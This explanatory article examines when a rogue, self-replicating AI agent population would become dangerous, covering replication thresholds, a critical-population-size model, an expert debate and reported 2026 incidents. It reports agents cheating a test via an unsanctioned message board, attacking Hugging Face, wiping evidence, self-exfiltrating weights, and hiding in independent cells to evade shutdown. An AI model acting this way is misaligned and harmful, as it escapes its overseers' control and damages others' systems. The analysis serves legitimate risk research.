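# When would a rogue AI population become dangerous? Thresholds of size, wealth and capability

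## What a rogue AI population is and what a threshold would measure

A rogue AI population is a group of running AI agents that no person or organisation authorises and that can add more agents to the group. The agents might be copies of one model or a mixture of several, and they might run on stolen computers or on ones they pay to rent. Nobody has yet reported a rogue population that sustains itself. Researchers have started to prepare for one, but they disagree about when it would turn from a nuisance into a serious danger. Some focus on the number of agents, others on how capable the model is, how much money the agents control or what they can do in the physical world. Some people doubt that such a population would ever achieve much.

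Part of the disagreement is about what "threshold" means. The number of agents or dollars a population needs to survive may be quite different from the number it needs to grow, and neither number measures how much harm it could do.

### What the population consists of

An agent here means a program built around a large language model that can take actions as well as write text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step towards its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, converts the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. Further software, the scaffold, supplies tools such as a memory or control of a computer's screen. Because of the loop, an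 agent that fails to break into a server can try a different approach, which a simple computer worm with a fixed list of tricks cannot do. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying understanding or intent.

The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs and that are adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run copies. Each new agent therefore starts with all the skill of the existing ones, and a population that doubles its hardware can double in size without having to train the new agents.

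Hardware costs money to buy, rent and power, so the agents need an income or a way to make somebody else pay. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical treatment of such populations, points to cryptojacking as a precedent for the latter. In cryptojacking, hackers secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

"Rogue" refers to authority, not to size or malice. Crawley and Tanaka recount that in 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question in the mathematics of fluids. Those agents were not a rogue population, because they worked for OpenAI. A hundred agents directed by a criminal are not one either, until he walks away or loses the ability to stop them. Rogue agents need not have disobeyed anyone. A commentator whom Fortune (2026) quoted on a recent case at the AI company Anthropic thought such language risky,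 since the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". An agent can do that and still end up running where nobody has authorised it to run.

Crawley and Tanaka count as members only active systems that can take part in adding others. They leave out machines, processes and idle copies of the weights, so if the agents place a model's weights on 1,000 servers and start it on one of them, the population grows by one. A controller and the helpers it directs also count as one agent when they act as a single system. This convention is sensible, but it leaves out differences that could matter. Two populations of 100 may differ enormously in computing power if each agent in one has fifty helpers and those in the other have none. The count also excludes dormant copies, which might make a population much harder to eradicate.

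### Three ways to gain an agent

The simplest way is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it on computing power that the agents have bought or stolen. Nobody has to steal the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. But the population is limited to models that somebody has chosen to release.

Agents could also run a copy of a model whose weights the developer meant to keep private. A human might have stolen the weights, or the model might have transferred them to an outside server itself, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic has studied self-exfiltration in fictional test scenarios. Copied weights could give a population a frontier-class model, meaning one about as capable as the leading developers' best models at the time. The agents would still have to obtain the hardware to run it.

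Rogue agents can also use a system that somebody else hosts. AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, and a customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a kind of password tied to a billing account. With a stolen key, or money to open an account, an agent can start more agents on the company's machines without access to the weights. It may also recruit an agent that is already running for someone else, who keeps paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka count these recruits as additions, so a population can grow without copying anything.

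The route affects how defenders can shut the population down. A host can cancel a key or close an account, which stops every agent that depends on it. If the agents run on downloaded or copied weights, defenders have to find the machines. Recruitment also complicates things for the population, because agents built on different models and deployed by different owners may not pursue the same goals. Goal coherence is the degree to which the agents keep pursuing the same goals over time and when they lose touch with one another. The definition of a rogue population doesn't require it.

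### Where the idea came from and where things stand

Earlier writers discussed this danger under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the term in July 2023, when its name was still ARC Evals, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The definition comes from METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

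- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list because they wanted a standard that would still bound the risk if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. They found that the agents they tested in 2023 fell far short of it, but they worried about what would follow if a system met it, largely because of the number of copies. Once a system could multiply outside human control, people would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years. The copies could spend money to increase their numbers, train more advanced successors, or work on skills needed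 for catastrophic harm, such as designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes like ransomware and blackmail could do significant damage at that scale.

ARA, however, describes the abilities of a single system and doesn't account for people trying to stop it. This is clearest in Anthropic's version. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes Anthropic as setting out to measure, in part, whether a model could survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". A system might manage that and still have all its copies shut down within weeks once people started looking for them.

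By late 2026 AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems and out of the environments meant to hold them, but nobody had observed a full escape followed by self-sustaining growth. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such activity into four types: breaking in, which means gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery; breaking out; full escape; and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that the first two had happened, while the last two remained hypothetical but perhaps nearby.

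The known incidents fit that description. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during pre-release testing, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agents running Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence, according to Fortune. The lack of anything worse is reassuring only to the extent that people could detect it. Ritika Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

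### Survival, growth and danger

A population reaches the survival threshold when it replaces the agents it loses and so persists. It loses agents when they run out of money, lose access to a machine, or are detected and shut down, and the loss rate is the fraction lost in a given period. The population reaches the growth threshold when it starts adding agents faster than it loses them and keeps growing. It reaches the danger threshold when it could cause catastrophic harm, or when nobody could defeat it any longer.

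Survival and growth are a matter of bookkeeping. In the simplest case that Crawley and Tanaka treat, the agents work independently. Each of *N* agents makes one attempt per period to add others, an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success brings in κ new agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The expected change is then

*N* × (κ*q* − μ),

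which is positive when *q* is greater than μ/κ. If a success brings in two agents and the population loses a tenth of its members every week, each agent's weekly attempt has to succeed more than 5% of the time. The size of the population multiplies gains and losses alike, so it makes no difference to the direction: ten agents shrink or grow at the same percentage rate as ten thousand. Cooperation between agents can change this and create a critical population size, below which a population shrinks and above which it grows.

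A hypothetical population of 100 agents loses 20% of its members every month. If each agent adds an average of 0.1 new ones a month, the population shrinks by 10% a month, leaving about 28 agents after a year. At 0.2, it stays at 100 and has reached the survival threshold. At 0.3, it grows by 10% a month, to about 314 agents after one year and 985 after two. These calculations don't show whether the population is dangerous.

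Now suppose the badly guarded servers within its reach have room for only 1,000 agents. Growth stops there, with 200 agents lost and 200 added every month. If each agent brings in $500 a month through petty fraud, the population takes $6 million a year. The police would have good reason to shut it down, but at that rate the agents would need more than 160 years to steal a billion dollars. The population has passed the survival and growth thresholds, but it will never reach the danger threshold unless something else changes.

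The result in this example depends on the ceiling on servers, and Crawley and Tanaka leave such ceilings out of their basic model. They assume that computing power, credentials and recruitable systems do not run short, and that the loss rate stays the same as the population grows. They also explain how to drop both assumptions by letting κ and μ vary with *N*. Whether a real population would hit a ceiling early, late or not at all is one of the main points of disagreement in this debate.

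A program can spread very fast and still fall well short of disaster. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, as Azhar (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*. University and defence computers crashed, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. The internet community then recovered and set up a dedicated emergency response team. The worm was much simpler than an AI and could not earn money or change its methods, so it is a poor guide to how an AI population would fare.

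A rogue population could also be dangerous while it is shrinking. For example, a dozen agents running a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### What counts as dangerous

California's legislators have put numbers on catastrophe. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), a law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

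- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

People fear that a rogue population would commit crimes unsupervised and evade control, so the numbers are a usable yardstick. Other parts of the definition fit less well. Agents that stole $1 million in each of 2,000 unconnected frauds would have taken $2 billion, but arguably no single fraud would count as a catastrophic incident. SB 53 also defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a population that ran a smaller open-weight model would fall outside the definition whatever it did. These limits make more sense in rules for companies,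 which is what the legislators were writing.

A billion dollars is also small compared with the damage that crime already does. Sourbut puts the global damage from cybercrime and malicious software at trillions of dollars a year and calls it "largely manageable". Even one trillion a year is about $2.7 billion a day. A rogue AI population could pass California's billion-dollar threshold in one very bad incident and leave most of the world little changed.

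Other writers use definitions that require far more harm. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and that might endanger societies, the human species or the biosphere. If "a large fraction" means a tenth of humanity, his standard is harm to about 800 million people, roughly 16 million times the 50 casualties in the Californian standard. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a rogue population and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

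A population that nobody can defeat is a different kind of danger, since it may not have hurt anyone yet. Whether a population can be defeated can be defined fairly exactly by comparing its gains and losses. Defenders can raise the loss rate by searching harder, patching servers, closing accounts and seizing machines. If the highest loss rate they can sustain is still below the rate at which the population replaces its members, they cannot eliminate it. A population that survives only because nobody tries hard enough to remove it does not meet this definition. For example, a few hundred agents on forgotten servers might last for years because the last of them are not worth the effort of finding, though a serious search would still eliminate them.

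The Californian numbers are an absolute threshold, meaning a fixed level of danger. A threshold based on whether anyone can defeat a population is relative, because it depends on how strong defenders and rivals are and what they are willing to give up. In 1988 institutions could tolerate disconnecting from the network for days, since most businesses and households were not yet online. Disconnecting would be far more disruptive now. A population could therefore cross a relative threshold without adding any agents, if its opponents came to depend more on the machines it runs on.

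## The view that rogue populations would stay marginal

A threshold measured relative to defenders' strength can also rise. Developers, governments and police forces will have AI of their own, and if their strength grows faster than a rogue population's, the population could expand for years without becoming a serious danger. People who hold this view accept that rogue agents might survive, but think they would be too poor and too far behind the best models to matter much.

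The fullest case that rogue AI populations would stay marginal comes from a forum debate. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) argued that people were neglecting the danger and needed a treaty against the spread of such systems. He thought that once agents could hide and resist shutdown, selection would favour the copies that were best at preserving themselves and push them towards a takeover. He put the probability of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took the opposite view in replies that now appear in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*.

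Ngo limited his claim to models of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability. Superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, could do everything he expected ordinary rogue agents to fail at, and he agreed that a rogue population of them "would be pretty terrible".

### Why the agents would fall behind

Rogue agents would have to operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people's attempts to find them and shut them down. Hiding would take effort that they could otherwise put into earning money or improving themselves.

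A rogue population that survived would still lose relevance if its model fell behind. The leading developers keep improving their models, so even a model that was the world's best when it escaped would soon be outdated. Ngo argued that to keep up, the agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers improve their models, with far less computing power. As an invented example, suppose a population starts with 1% of a leading developer's computing power. If it doubles its supply every year while the developer triples its own, then after three years the population has eight times as much as it began with, but only about 0.3% as much as the developer. To draw level in those three years, it would have to multiply its supply about fourteenfold every year.

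If Ngo is right, a rogue population could be rich and still unable to grow. A population that spent millions of dollars on computing power would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and he saw many ways for the authorities to detect and suppress one. He thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power with it.

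Segerie worried that if AI developers paused, rogue agents would carry on improving. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue agents too. This is plausible, since a government that can find and inspect every large data centre can also find many of the places where a big population might run. It's less obvious that it could throttle small groups of agents on scattered machines.

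### Why authorised systems may be the greater worry

While rogue agents struggle to survive, companies and governments will be running millions of other AIs. Some of these may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and people will give some of them very sensitive work, including developing more capable AI. A misaligned system inside a company doesn't need to steal hardware or hide its existence, because the company gives it computing power, passwords and considerable trust. For this reason, Ngo found it much more concerning that AIs might subvert important human institutions from within. Most such systems would fall outside the definition of a rogue population because they are authorised.

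Ngo compared worrying about rogue populations to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China each feared that the other would be first to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea's programme could still cause trouble, but it would always be much smaller than theirs and would fall further behind as they advanced. If the two powers found the political will to end their race, they could also deal with North Korea, for instance through Chinese pressure.

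The comparison with North Korea fits some parts of the argument better than others. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and still has its arsenal, so a marginal power can pass an absolute threshold, such as the ability to destroy a city, and keep that ability for decades. Pressure may also work differently on AIs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a possible state-level threat to the United States, one that has unfamiliar motives and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Ngo's argument doesn't require that the agents can be deterred, though, because governments could put pressure on the people who sell them computing power.

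He also thought that people had misunderstood why researchers test for autonomous replication. In his account, it began mainly as a benchmark that was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracked, and people then mistook it for a danger in itself. Some later history fits this. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates self-replication as a precursor to AIs evading human control, and past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. But Kinniment and colleagues already worried about large numbers of copies in 2023, so the danger was part of the idea from early on.

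Ngo considered the benchmark a low bar, because most people could do the kind of tasks needed to buy computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that an agent would have to be a decent software engineer. Ngo said this was probably right, but he still expected a large gap between such an agent and one capable of the expert or superhuman hacking involved in the more plausible disasters.

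### Replies in the same debate

Greenblatt agreed that replication alone was not a very compelling danger. He was more worried about what would happen if people wanted to slow AI down. The falling-behind argument assumes that the leading developers keep advancing. If they stop, agents with a moderate ability to improve themselves might overtake them. In the example above, a population that doubled its computing power every year would take less than seven years to catch up with a developer whose supply had stopped growing. Authorities can track down an ordinary AI project through its human employees, but a rogue population would not need any, and it could have a vast supply of skilled labour.

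Greenblatt guessed that having fairly powerful AIs at large might make a serious effort to slow AI development 20% less likely to work, so an effort with a 50% chance of success would have a 40% chance instead. He thought there was maybe a 60% chance that Ngo's claim about throttling was true, but he did not find that reassuring enough. He suspected that cutting rogue agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the developers down. Ngo's argument strictly requires only that the agents stay weak for as long as the slowdown lasts, though even a little remaining access matters more the longer it goes on.

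Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, argued that even roughly human-level agents might be hard to eliminate. The agents could recruit people to buy GPUs, the chips that run AI models, or to set up fake companies to buy them. They could then place the hardware with data-centre operators who ask few questions. If the agents split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security arrangements, discovering one cell would not necessarily expose the others. Wijk pointed out that governments have struggled to eradicate insurgent groups and hacker networks despite having enormous resources.

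Wijk thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as people handled newer chips more carefully. He did not claim that they could take 5% of the world's GPUs or match a well-funded legitimate organisation. Nor did he claim that these skills alone would let the agents take over or do significant damage, which he thought would probably require much greater capabilities, far more resources, or an existing place in something like the military. He did not regard "somewhat dumb AI agents" replicating their way to a massive disaster as a key danger to focus on.

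Wijk and Ngo therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a later post about agents that copy themselves, separates how hard it would be to shut such agents down from how much harm they would do. Wijk's argument is about shutting them down, and it suggests that a population could stay above the survival threshold even under heavy pursuit. Ngo's main claim is about harm, and Wijk mostly accepts it as long as nobody slows down AI development.

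Others doubted that rogue AIs would be heavily pursued. One participant knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI existing, provided it obeyed other laws, and noted that shutting such AIs down worldwide would take the cooperation of dozens of countries or hacking operations abroad. This participant saw only about a 60% chance that humanity would respond cautiously enough to hunt them all down. Ngo answered that it depends on scale, since a large criminal operation gives the authorities more to find. That seems right, but agents that stay small or do nothing alarming for a long time might still escape pursuit.

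Segerie also questioned whether the agents would have to improve themselves. Programmers around the world are already working out how to shrink open-weight models and spread them across ordinary machines, and a rogue population could download the results. This is a good objection to the falling-behind argument in its original form. As long as people keep releasing better open-weight models, a population could trail the leading developers by a fairly steady interval without doing any research. Defenders would still have newer models, however.

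Donald Hobson, another participant, objected to the comparison with AIs inside companies. He likened it to dismissing a snake bite because the grenade in your hand will kill you first. Even if misaligned systems inside companies are the larger danger, people would still have to deal with the ones outside.

### How the premises have fared since 2024

The premise that rogue agents must pay for computing power looks weaker now. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that AI agents make possible a worm that devises a new attack for each target and runs open-weight models on the machines it has broken into. An agent that uses its victims' hardware makes no payments for anyone to block. Attackers might not need to add a noticeable load to that hardware either, because they could hijack agents that other people are already running. A comment on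 *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 post warning about such worms, describes self-copying instructions that would do this. According to *New website*, a post on a cryptography blog, OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass such instructions on, but the blogger had not seen a case outside tests.

The falling-behind argument has held up better. The machines that a worm can easily take over are mostly ordinary ones that can't run the largest models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that a rogue frontier-class system would have to copy or recreate its own weights, and might need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. It also warns that there is "no single off switch" once agents start replicating beyond the machines they began on. Together, these claims describe something like Wijk's picture of a population that is hard to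 remove but far from the frontier.

Defenders of the marginal view made a similar case in 2026, arguing that the leading models would find and fix security flaws before weaker rogue agents could exploit them, and that computing power good enough for the best models is so valuable that its owners would notice a theft. One of them forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI. Much depends on whether ordinary organisations use the new defences. In reply, a security practitioner estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The practitioner had tried to adjust this estimate for a biased sample, since clients tend to call just after they have been hacked.

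Recent incidents cast doubt on the idea that rogue agents would be constantly pursued. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major cases of agents escaping their test environments and taking unauthorised actions. In the latest to become public, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times impersonating its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known for months before it disclosed this. Outsiders have continued to find traces of agent activity on public websites, according to *New website*. If developers and website owners can miss such activity or delay disclosing it, rogue agents might not always be struggling to survive. But in the case at the AI Security Institute, an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, did set off a security alert.

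The same incidents support Ngo's claim that the greater danger lies inside institutions, since a developer or a government institute was running the agents in all three. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example. METR and Redwood Research investigated it, and Wijk reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. Of these, 700 joined the attack. The agents did not need to earn money or steal hardware to become so numerous, because OpenAI had started them all. According to Techdirt, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that only a few agents had broken out.

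This evidence is somewhat lopsided. Developers have the most capable agents and keep records of what they do, so incidents inside their companies are more likely and easier to reconstruct than incidents on some forgotten server. Still, researchers are paying more attention to what happens there. Wijk and Cotra have also led a study of what newly trained models could get away with in the companies that built them, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes in *Landmark new METR report*.

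Nobody has tested whether a world that paused AI development could also limit rogue agents. The question has become more practical because the incidents of 2026 led more researchers to call for a slowdown, as Techdirt reported that September. Even some defenders of the marginal view make an exception for a pause. They expect rogue agents to stay weak because better models will defend the world's computers, and they worry that a rule against deploying those models would remove the strongest defense against rogue agents.

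## The view that there is a critical population size

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard University and NTT Research, argued that the size of a rogue AI population can by itself determine whether it survives. With the same model, tools and defenders, a hundred agents might die out while a thousand kept growing. The case for expecting rogue agents to stay marginal, by contrast, depends on their being weak and poor compared with their opponents, and hardly at all on their number.

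A rogue AI population can have a critical size if its agents cooperate and bigger teams succeed more often than smaller ones. It can't have one if the agents work alone, because its size then doesn't affect whether it grows.

Biologists call a similar pattern in nature an Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, calls the effect strong if populations below some critical size shrink, and weak if they still grow but more slowly than larger ones. Crawley and Tanaka argue that cooperating AI agents could show a strong Allee effect.

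### The equations

Suppose that all the agents pool their efforts in one joint attempt per period. The population then changes according to

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × [κ*p*(*N*) − μ],

where

- *N* is the number of agents at time *t*, and d*N*/d*t* is the rate at which it changes;
- τ is the average length of an attempt, which also serves as the period;
- *p*(*N*) is the probability that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds;
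- κ is the average number of new agents that a success adds for each existing agent;
- μ is the loss rate per period.

The population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call the critical success probability, *p*<sub>crit</sub>. If μ is at least as large as κ, gains can't exceed losses even when success is certain, so no population will grow, whatever its size.

To work out how *p*(*N*) rises with *N*, they treat each attempt as a search. The agents have to find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and hardware, set up the new agent and check that it works. Each stage offers several options, many of them dead ends, so the possible routes form a tree. If each level multiplies the number of routes by *B*, the work of exploring the tree grows exponentially with depth. When *B* is 2, for example, a team has to do about twice as much work to look one level deeper.

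Crawley and Tanaka then assume that looking deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, at a rate ρ per level. They also assume that *N* agents do *N* times as much useful work as one. Each doubling of the population therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining failures:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>) × (*N*/*N*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>.

*N*<sub>ref</sub> is a tested population size, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate at that size. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how fast the chance of joint failure falls as more agents work together. In the search tree, β equals ρ/ln *B*, but researchers could also estimate it directly by comparing the success rates of teams of different sizes.

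The critical population size is the one at which *p*(*N*) equals *p*<sub>crit</sub>:

*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>ref</sub> × [(1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>crit</sub>)]<sup>1/β</sup>.

### A worked example

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that 16 succeed 10% of the time. They would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses, so a population of that size would shrink. The collaboration gain is 0.035, which means that doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. With repeated doubling, the success rate rises to 12.2% for 32 agents, 16.3% for 128 and 20.3% for 512. The critical size is therefore about 463, even though the laboratory's results hardly look alarming and no agent has become more capable.

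The result is very sensitive to the inputs, because the formula raises a ratio to the power of 1/β. Small changes to the example have large effects:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| No change | about 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 instead of 0.035 | about 86 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.0175 | about 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | about 90 |
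| Agents need to succeed 25% of the time instead of 20% | about 2,900 |
| Agents need to succeed 30% of the time | about 21,000 |

A modest improvement in the model can therefore cut the critical size by four-fifths. If defenders instead raise the loss rate by a quarter, so that the agents need a 25% success rate, the critical size becomes about six times as large.

Nobody knows the collaboration gain for the task that matters here, which is adding more agents. Gains fitted to OpenAI's published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws range from 0.025 to 0.069, which in this example would put the critical size from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents.

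Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the critical size "takeoff", but it can be slow. A loss rate of 10% and a κ of 0.5 give the 20% requirement in the example. At those values, a population of 1,000 grows by about 1% per period and takes roughly 100 periods to reach 10,000. That is about two years if an attempt lasts a week, or four days if it lasts an hour.

### What the result depends on

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and state its assumptions so that others can change them. These include a constant loss rate and an unlimited supply of computing power. If large populations are easier to detect, the loss rate μ rises with *N*, and growth may stop at some upper size or never start. *How Hives Collapse* includes a case in which a honey bee hive collapses if it is below a critical size and shrinks if it is above a certain larger size.

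Scarcity has a similar effect, because each success then adds fewer agents per member. A population with a critical size of 463 would never take off by itself if the machines it could reach had room for only 400 agents.

The example also assumes that each success adds newcomers in proportion to the population, so a success by 1,000 agents adds ten times as many as a success by 100. That makes sense if the agents discover a flaw that opens many machines at once, since every agent can then use it to set up others, but much less sense if they have broken into one company with 50 suitable servers. If each success added 50 agents regardless of the population's size, then with the example's success rates and a 10% loss rate the population would settle at about 73. It could not stay above 500 even if every attempt succeeded. Real break-ins probably include both kinds. The Morris worm spread to thousands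 of machines through a few common weaknesses, whereas a stolen API key gives access to a single account.

The agents also have to combine their work effectively. If they duplicate some of it, so that useful work grows only as *N*<sup>0.72</sup>, the critical size in the example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If they depend on a shared channel or coordinator that becomes overloaded, their useful work might level off instead. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the critical size is then about 550, but every population shrinks if the collaboration gain is below roughly 0.026. In another variant, extra agents get in each other's way, and the population grows only while it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. The agents could avoid that upper limit by leaving some members idle or splitting into independent groups. If the agents don't pool their work at all, or don't share a goal that would lead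 them to do so, there is no critical size.

Crawley and Tanaka also keep the mix of agents fixed as the population grows. A population that recruits whatever agents it can find might become less capable on average, which would raise its critical size.

Finally, the equation describes average growth and ignores luck. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* treats the threshold as a sharp line for populations without random variation, and uses the probability of extinction to measure the vulnerability of small populations. Luck matters a lot when all the agents depend on one joint attempt. With a loss rate of 10% and κ at 0.5, a success leaves the population 40% larger and a failure leaves it 10% smaller. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, so the population breaks even on average. But one success and four failures leave 92% of the original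 number of agents, so a typical population at the critical size slowly shrinks while a few lucky ones grow enormously. For the typical population to hold steady, about 24% of attempts must succeed, which in the example takes around 1,900 agents instead of 463.

### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka are worried because developers deploy far larger groups of agents than anyone has tested for this danger. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that current agents are near a critical size, or that one exists for them.

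Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers raise the number of agents step by step in controlled environments and measure, at each step, how often the agents succeed at hacking or at copying themselves out. Developers would also estimate how many new agents the captured hardware could run and how quickly unauthorised agents get shut down. From these figures they could estimate the critical size and keep their deployments below it. They would have to repeat this for every new generation of models, since a more capable model has a lower critical size. Crawley and Tanaka call the gradual increase "population pacing" and the testing "ecological red teaming", after the practice of attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues also use ecological models, from which they derive three indicators of AI risk.

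Experiments on a much simpler task support the idea that small tests can mislead. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study in which randomly paired agents earned a reward whenever they picked the same word. Larger populations became more predictable until they settled on one word almost every time, but the size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Sometimes a group settled on the word that its members individually disliked. For one pair of words, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, according to City St George's, a university in London. A test with five agents could therefore have pointed to the opposite result from a test with six. Because the agents were choosing words rather than hacking, the study doesn't indicate what the critical size for growth might be.

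Some of the quantities in the model would be hard to measure in a laboratory. A developer can test how often its agents break into a simulated network, but the loss rate depends on how hard people outside the laboratory would search for rogue agents, and nobody has yet had to hunt down a large population of them.

The proposal would help most against populations that begin inside a company. In the model, a dozen escaped agents die out gradually unless they get a better AI model or their pursuers ease off. A population usually has to start large to grow, and a developer's own deployments are an obvious place for thousands of agents to go wrong together. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are the nearest real case, though nothing suggests that they could have sustained themselves outside OpenAI. Pacing by developers would do little about a criminal who starts thousands of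 open-weight agents on stolen machines and then loses control of them.

### How many agents it would take to win

Crawley and Tanaka's equations have no term for harm, so a population of 500 might be above its critical size and still be too weak to resist a police force.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that even AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Many earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that wins through inventions or manipulation beyond human ability.

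His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual work a human can takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the model could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

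Karnofsky expects such a population to grow from there. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on what they already have, until they numbered in the billions and had an economy as big as the human one. He compares them to a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

The figures come from a forecast in which this kind of AI arrives around 2036, and they are sensitive to its assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be tens of millions of copies instead of hundreds of millions. The assumption that the AIs cooperate matters more. Karnofsky sets aside the question of why they would turn on humanity and assumes that they coordinate, even when different companies and governments built them. He also uses this assumption to answer the objection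 that rival AIs would keep one another in check. If many of the AIs stayed loyal to their owners, that objection would be much stronger.

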